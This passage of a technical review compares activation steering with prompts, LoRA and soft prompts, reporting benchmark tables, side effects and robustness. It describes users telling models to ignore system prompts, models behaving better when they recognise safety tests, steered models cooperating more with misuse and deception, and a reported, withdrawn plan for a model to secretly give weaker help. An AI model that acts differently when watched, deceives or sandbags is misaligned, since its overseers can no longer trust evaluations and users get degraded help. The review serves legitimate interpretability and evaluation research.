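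The expressive power of LoRA and ReFT does not easily explain their results on the larger models. ReFT includes constant steering as a special case, yet it scored about a third as high as a single vector on the 27B model. This may be partly because it acted only on the prompt tokens. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a more exhaustive search for settings might show how well LoRA and ReFT can perform.

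### Comparing at equal coherence

*Steer Like the LLM* also compared steering with prompting on three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up). It adjusted the steering strength until a judge rated the steered answers as coherent as the prompted ones, then measured how strongly the answers showed each trait.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
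| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector imitating a prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-dependent strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector imitating a prompt, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The standard method, a difference-in-means vector at one layer, scored about a third to a half as high as the prompt. Its scores rose to between 46 and 75 when the required coherence was lowered to 80 out of 100. Steering at every layer made a much larger difference than letting the strength vary, and constant vectors matched or beat the prompt on two of the three models.

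The best imitation also produced activations similar to the prompt's. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the paper measured the distance between the activation shifts caused by steering and by the prompt, relative to the size of the prompt's shift. From layer 10 onwards, the token-dependent method came closer to the prompt than other prompts with an equivalent instruction did. Steering at a single layer left the activations at that layer further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but the gap narrowed in later layers. A simple intervention can therefore nearly substitute for a prompt, in activations as well as behaviour, but it must be trained to imitate a prompt that already works.

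### Steering only the first few tokens

Most of this steering acts on every token the model generates, whereas a prompt is in place before the answer begins, and later tokens only attend to it. Zhu and Zhu tested steering with the same timing as a prompt. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. They call this Prefix Steering, but it is unrelated to trained prefixes.

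The models tested were Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three of the five tasks were to answer harmful requests safely, to write with positive sentiment and to be polite. The other two were to end the solution to a mathematics problem with the answer in a box or in plain text. Zhu and Zhu measured lost capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for the first three tasks, and by accuracy on the mathematics problems for the other two. They used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

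In OLMo 3 7B, steering a short span of tokens kept most of the safety gain from steering every token, and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy less. Longer spans added only modest control and reduced accuracy more. Across the other models and tasks, steering spans of one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering while preserving more capability, though full steering achieved stronger control in some cases. The pattern also held for COAST, which rotates activations towards a direction without changing their length.

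Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so the plain-text instruction has to overcome that tendency. If this is right, steering is most useful where a prompt asks for something the model tends not to do. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because Zhu and Zhu could choose among nine layers and four strengths for additive steering, while the prompt for each task was fixed.

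The four strengths were also spaced a factor of ten apart. When steering is applied at every token, one strength may be too weak and the next too strong, which would put full steering at a disadvantage. Other tests on OLMo 3 7B partly address this concern. Zhu and Zhu let the strength decay gradually, or adjusted it to the text at each token, and neither approach consistently beat steering on short spans in both control and capability.

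The effect may last after steering stops because steering changes the first word of the answer, which then shapes the rest. In one example, the model began its answer with "Sorry" and then refused, as it might have done if someone had written that word for it. Similarly, Sinii and colleagues found that appending the word "To" gave three quarters of the benefit of a trained vector. The first word is less likely to explain the format of an answer that comes after long reasoning. In that case, the keys and values of the steered token may matter, since later tokens can still attend to them, as they would to a prompt. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

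### Adding steering to a prompt or a fine-tuned model

If a vector did exactly what a prompt does, adding it to the prompt might help little. *Steer Like the LLM* tested this on 12 kinds of formatting instruction, such as dividing an answer into sections. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each model followed. The steering was token-dependent and applied at one layer, and for this test the paper trained it on the desired answers instead of on activations. The last column is calculated from the others and shows the percentage expected if the prompt and the vector failed independently and either one were enough for success.

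| Model | Neither | Steering only | Prompt only | Both | Both, if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 11.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 | 95.2 |

For Phi-3 mini, for example, the prompt fails 27.5% of the time and steering fails 37.2%. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail together in 0.275 × 0.372 = 10.2% of cases. In all four models, the measured results are close to the figure calculated this way for that model, which suggests that the prompt and the vector often fail on different inputs.

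Part of the reason is probably that the prompt can supply details the vector lacks, while the vector makes the model more likely to comply. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction include such a detail, such as the number of sections, which a vector for "use sections" doesn't contain.

The gain from combining a prompt with a steering vector doesn't by itself show that the two work differently. Suppose an instruction needs a shift of 2 along some direction, and the prompt and the vector each supply 1.2. Each fails alone and they succeed together, even though their effects are identical. In the account of Bigelow and colleagues, examples and steering add up because they act on the same belief. A lack of gain wouldn't prove equivalence either, since the prompt alone might already have achieved all that was possible. Comparing the combination with a more emphatic prompt would be more informative.

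The combination also lowered the text's coherence from 81.5 to 75.5 in Mistral 7B but hardly changed it in Gemma 2 9B. With constant vectors at every layer, coherence fell by about ten points in both Phi-3 mini and Gemma 2 2B.

Combining steering with fine-tuning goes back to Panickssery and colleagues. *First-Order Steering* (2026) notes that their vectors work together with fine-tuning. In a sense, most steering experiments combine the two, because the models have already been instruction-tuned. A vector for apple trees plainly adds something to instruction tuning. Combining methods that aim at the same behaviour is more informative, but there is less evidence that it helps. For example, Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and an adapter jointly and found at best small gains over a single larger LoRA.

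### Side effects and reliability

An intervention can achieve its intended effect and still change many other behaviours. Ostermann and colleagues call the absence of such side effects specificity. To measure it for steering, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models towards each of 67 behaviours, such as concision or refusal, and recorded the effect on all the others. The size of the side effects depended mainly on the target behaviour. The paper could also predict, before any steering, whether another behaviour would increase or decrease. Its method estimates from ordinary text how a steering vector changes as it passes through the layers, then uses linear classifiers to identify which behaviours the result resembles. So the side effects come at least partly from the vector's overlap with other concepts, and not only from general damage to the model.

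Steering also damages the model's output more generally. In AxBench, raising the strength steadily lowered the instruction-following score for every steering method. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that coherence dropped to 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting, and that steered models often lost track of the user's question. Even so, steering matched or exceeded prompting on personality traits and misaligned behaviour. It did much worse when the model had to speak as a specific public figure, which requires facts about that person. This fits the view that a fixed shift can bring out a disposition more easily than it can supply knowledge.

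Fine-tuning also has side effects. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compared LoRA with steering of the attention queries as ways to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct more truthful, using the same numbers of training examples for both. Steering scored substantially higher on truthfulness at every number of examples. On four benchmarks of general ability, LoRA's scores fell steadily as the number of examples grew, while the paper's own steering method stayed close to the unsteered model. This result applies to the small sets of contrasting examples that people use for steering. When Sinii and colleagues used thousands of mathematics problems, LoRA mostly outperformed steering vectors.

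Prompts usually leave a model's fluency intact, but a user can argue with them. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by trying to keep concepts out of answers. Under ordinary conditions, a system prompt forbidding the concept worked better than a vector with negative strength. On Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 1.258 and 1.031 out of 2. They then trained vectors for 20 formatting rules and had the user tell the model to ignore the system prompt:

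| Defence | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompts did worse on larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. In a second attack on the 12B model, the user filled the context with examples of answers that broke the rule. The vector again protected the model much better than a system prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it.

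## What control at inference time adds

Hostile users found steering vectors harder to overcome than system prompts, but a trained adapter might have been just as hard to overcome. To find out what steering itself contributes, we have to compare it with prompts and with its closest substitutes, which are a changed bias, a soft prompt, and a switchable LoRA. The developer keeps a switchable LoRA separate from the model's weights so that software can scale it or turn it off.

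### The case that steering adds little

Panickssery, who led the early work on steering Llama 2, wrote in a LessWrong comment that her first reaction to papers that use steering to change behaviour is that the idea is naive. Developers train a model and then adjust its activations with a hand-made rule, when they could instead train for the behaviour they want by finding better data or changing the reward. Such hand-made adjustments go against what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that general methods using more compute tend to beat hand-designed ones.

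Panickssery still saw a reason to continue the work. A developer may not know how to express a change in a prompt or a dataset, but the model may have learned a concept that captures it, and steering can use that concept directly. One reader replied that this applies better to steering with sparse-autoencoder features than to vectors made from contrasting prompts. Panickssery partly agreed, but thought contrastive vectors might still capture the concept better than training on the same prompts would, because a vector has fewer degrees of freedom. She said she should check for newer research on this.

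Another reader replied that a steering vector is little more than a rank-one LoRA made in an unusual way. A LoRA can add almost the same vector at every token, to within about 6%, by using a large component that activations share. One can set its weights by hand, without training. Changing a bias term adds exactly the same vector, as the bias identity shows.

A third reader had assumed that steering was for safety and interpretability. Panickssery replied that she meant controlling models in production, for truthfulness or style. The reader then answered her original question by saying that developers can't just train for the behaviour they want because they don't always get it. But vectors carry the same risk, since vectors trained on vulnerable code led to harmful answers.

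In forum comments, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that steering sometimes needs fewer examples than ordinary LoRA training. He thinks contrasting pairs may help by reducing noise, but he is unsure how much they matter and suggests that training could use them too. Steering can work better than a few worked examples when these leave the intended behaviour unclear, but he doesn't know how it compares with a carefully written prompt. He also gives little weight to the tokens that steering saves, because developers can use context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present.

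Greenblatt expects even less from steering when data is plentiful. If a developer had trained a model on many good demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning to improve some measure, he would be surprised if steering improved it further, unless the vector contained information that the demonstrations lacked. He had seen no compelling evidence that steering generalises better, and warned that tests on small datasets may only show which method needs fewer examples. Needing fewer examples could still matter when a developer has caught a model doing something very harmful and has only a few examples to train on.

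Later results support parts of both arguments. The RePS objective uses contrasting answers in gradient training, much as Greenblatt suggested. A single vector trained with RePS beat a LoRA on the largest Gemma model, so fewer degrees of freedom may help, as Panickssery proposed. But gradient descent produced that vector, and difference-in-means vectors did much worse than LoRA on AxBench. The benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the change to a constant vector, and training only a bias gives the same benefit.

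### Scoring steering as an interface

A more moderate view is that steering offers convenient controls rather than a new ability. Ostermann and colleagues compare adaptation methods on eight criteria: reliability (consistent behaviour on similar inputs), generalisation (working in settings absent from training), specificity (no side effects), compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability (how well several adaptations combine), usability and reversibility.

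They gave a plus where the literature commonly demonstrates a property, a minus where it consistently reports a limitation, and a zero where the evidence is mixed, scarce, or heavily dependent on the task. They ran no new experiments and call the scores "indicative rather than definitive".

| Criterion | Text prompt | Soft prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Difference-based steering | Trained steering (ReFT) |
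|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | + | + | − | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | 0 | 0 | − | + | 0 |
| Composability | + | + | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | + | + | − | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues judged the specificity of different methods by different standards, which weakens the evidence for what looks like steering's clearest advantage. They give difference-based steering a plus because it lowers scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 2–4%. They give LoRA a zero because it adapts a model to whole tasks instead of controlling fine details, but that describes what developers use LoRA for, not its side effects. They give ReFT a plus because it lets the developer choose layers and tokens,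 which doesn't show that other behaviours stay the same. Elsewhere in the paper, they list unintended side effects among steering's open problems.

Some other scores are also hard to defend. ReFT gets a zero for compute because training it takes about as much compute as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, yet LoRA and soft prompts get a plus. LoRA gets a plus for composability, although the main text calls clean composition of several LoRAs challenging. Part of the evidence that steering vectors combine comes from the "task vectors" of Ilharco's group, which are differences between model weights, not activations. The zero for usability partly reflects a lack of research, since Ostermann and colleagues say there is too little for a structured evaluation.

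Soft prompts and LoRA also get a plus for reversibility, so it doesn't distinguish steering from them. The minus for full fine-tuning is debatable, because a developer who has kept the original weights can load them again. The score for data efficiency is better supported. A vector can work with as few as two pairs of prompts, though Ostermann and colleagues cite a finding that stable results take about 80 to 100 pairs.

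### Which substitutes offer the same controls

The next table asks whether each substitute would provide the advantages that people claim for steering.

| Claimed advantage | Changed bias | Switchable LoRA | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable strength, including negative | Yes | Yes, but the shift depends on the input | Only in part |
| Choice of layer | Yes | Yes | No, but a prefix offers it |
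| Choice of token | If software switches it at each token | If software switches it at each token | If software hides it from some tokens |
| Easy removal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No use of context length | Yes | Yes | No |
| No gradients needed to make it | Yes, if it comes from a difference in means | Usually not | Usually not |

A bias that software can turn on or off at each token is the same thing as a steering vector. A LoRA can be controlled in nearly the same way, except that giving it a negative strength reverses a shift that varies across tokens rather than a fixed one.

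Prompts are harder to scale. With access to attention, one could multiply the raw weights of the prompt's tokens by m, so that their share becomes

λ = m S_C / (S_X + m S_C)

If S_C = S_X, the share is 0 at m = 0, 1/2 at m = 1 and 3/4 at m = 3. It never exceeds 1, and at m = −1 the formula divides by zero. A developer can instead get a negative strength by running the model with and without the prompt and extrapolating from the two sets of token scores. If the prompt raises the log-odds of Yes from 0 to 2, a strength of −1 gives log-odds of −2. This requires two runs for every token, whereas adding a vector takes almost no extra computation.

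Removing a vector partway through a conversation does not fully undo its effect. Later tokens can still attend to the keys and values of tokens that were steered earlier, and the text already written stays in the context. To remove the effect completely, the developer has to recompute those keys and values without the vector and perhaps discard some of the text. The same is true of a LoRA turned off halfway through an answer.

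The clearest practical advantage is therefore that a difference in means is quick to compute. That speed comes from the method used to find the vector, and the vector can just as well be added to a bias.

According to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in June 2026 that Fable 5 would secretly give less effective help in a narrow set of cases involving the development of frontier AI models. It planned to use methods including prompt modification and steering vectors, but withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong objections. The plan treated prompts and vectors as alternative means to the same end, which fits the interface view. It also illustrates Ostermann and colleagues' concern that applying steering dynamically makes it harder to say what caused a model's behaviour and who is accountable for it. Hidden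 system prompts create the same problem.

### Persona vectors and preventing a trait

Persona vectors, which Chen's group introduced in 2025, are among the best candidates for something that only steering can do. They are steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, an automated procedure can build the vector from just a plain-language description of the trait. It extracts the activations associated with the trait and selects the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Subtracting the vector can then suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

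A developer can also apply the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning to stop the model from learning that trait. The book calls this preventative training. If the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change to produce it.

For example, suppose a layer's output must shift by (2, 1) to fit one training example and by (2, −1) to fit another, and the shared part, (2, 0), is the unwanted trait. In ordinary training, the weights have to learn both shifts in full. If the developer adds (2, 0) throughout training, the weights only have to learn (0, 1) and (0, −1). Once the vector is removed, the model has learned the difference between the examples but not the trait. With a vector of (3, 0), the weights would learn to cancel the excess, and the finished model would be shifted by 1 in the direction opposite the trait. If part of the shared shift was useful, the finished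 model would lack that too.

This use of the vector also has substitutes. Adding the vector to a bias before training and subtracting it afterwards has exactly the same effect, provided the vector acts at every token. A frozen LoRA that produces the trait could serve the same purpose. A developer could also use inoculation prompting, which means asking for the trait in the training prompts and leaving the request out in deployment. The vector's advantages are that its strength is adjustable and that the developer doesn't have to train a LoRA or find the right wording.

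Developers can also use persona vectors for monitoring by measuring how far a model's activations point in the trait's direction. None of the three substitutes does this directly. However, monitoring only reads activations, and AxBench showed that a direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly.

Vectors can also be used to measure models during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steers 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and measures how much each trait increases compared with the unsteered checkpoint. For each trait, the layer and strength are the same at every checkpoint. This makes the comparison simple, but if activations grow during training, the same vector is smaller relative to the activations of later checkpoints.

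### Making a model less aware of being tested

Safety tests can mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. An evaluator can write "this is not a test" in the prompt, but the model may discount that statement. Steering can lower the model's internal estimate that it is being tested without adding any statement to the prompt. This is the strongest case for steering over prompting.

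In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an experiment with three steering vectors. Each came from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test, whether its outputs were monitored, or whether it behaved differently when observed. Anthropic subtracted each vector at all layers. As controls, it used vectors from unrelated pairs, such as prompts about a train arriving at or leaving a station.

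The strength was 0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength possible before the model's output became noticeably abnormal. Even a small strength can have a large effect because shifts in the residual stream accumulate. If ten layers each added 0.1 in about the same direction, the total shift would equal the length of a typical activation.

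Steering made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Deception and cooperation with harmful system prompts rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Some of the awareness vectors had smaller or nonsignificant effects, as did the controls. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The experiment used an early version of the model and slightly different scenarios from the main audit, so the figures don't carry over exactly to the version the partners received.

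The increase in misuse has at least two possible explanations. The model may behave better when it treats a scenario as a test, and steering may have stopped it from doing so. Or the vectors may have weakened its ability to detect suspicious requests, since test scenarios and real attempts at misuse can look alike. The random controls rule out a general effect of disturbing the model, but not the second explanation.

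It is also uncertain how much test awareness the steering removed. Anthropic built a detector for this awareness from a difference in means but found it noisy, and its readings correlated only weakly with those of a tool that translates activations into text. The model usually didn't mention the test when it showed awareness of one, so counting mentions doesn't fully measure how much awareness fell.

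Results from other models vary. *Tim Hua's Shortform* compares Anthropic's reports on two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Suppressing test awareness made both models mention tests less often, but it sometimes increased misaligned behaviour in Sonnet and had little effect on behaviour in Opus. Hua suggests that a change in training made Opus rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. He would also have preferred steering strong enough to eliminate remarks about tests. A reader objected that this might only suppress the remarks while the model remained aware of being tested.

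The effect can reverse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering open reasoning models towards awareness made them carry out more harmful tasks when the tasks were hypothetical. A plausible reason is that a model that treats the task as a test may also treat compliance as harmless. On tasks with real data, the effect differed between models, and steering towards unawareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks.

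Testing whether steering reveals how a model behaves in deployment requires a model whose deployment behaviour is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes one that researchers trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when it recognised a test. Steering with a vector computed from the model before this training made the trained model write code during tests as it would in deployment. This is good evidence that the method can work, but type hints are a much simpler behaviour than cooperation with misuse.

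### From a steering result to other methods

Because of the bias identity, if adding a vector at every token produces a behaviour, that is strong evidence that someone with access to the weights could produce it by fine-tuning. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning would produce it by accident, which depends on the training data. If the vector is added only at tokens the experimenter chose, a weight update that is always on must also make the model recognise those tokens to have the same effect.

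Whether a prompt could produce the same behaviour as steering is less certain, and the failure of prompts to reproduce steered activations exactly doesn't settle it. The vector's origin and strength provide some evidence. If the vector reproduces the average shift caused by real prompts, then at least some text shifts activations in that direction. Suppose ordinary prompts give activations a component between −1 and 3 along that direction. A behaviour that appears when steering raises the component to 2 might well appear under some prompt. If it appears only at 12, it may be a product of the steering itself. Finding a text that causes the same behaviour, as Akar did for answering in German, is better evidence than the vector's origin or strength.

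For a developer who wants to know what users could make a model do, a steering result like this is a reason to search for a prompt that produces the same behavior. A developer who plans to release the weights has more reason to act on the result directly, because anyone who downloads the model can add the same vector.

If steering fails to produce a behaviour, that is always weak evidence that it can't, because another vector, layer or strength might have worked. For example, the first AxBench score for trained constant vectors was far below what one vector could do.
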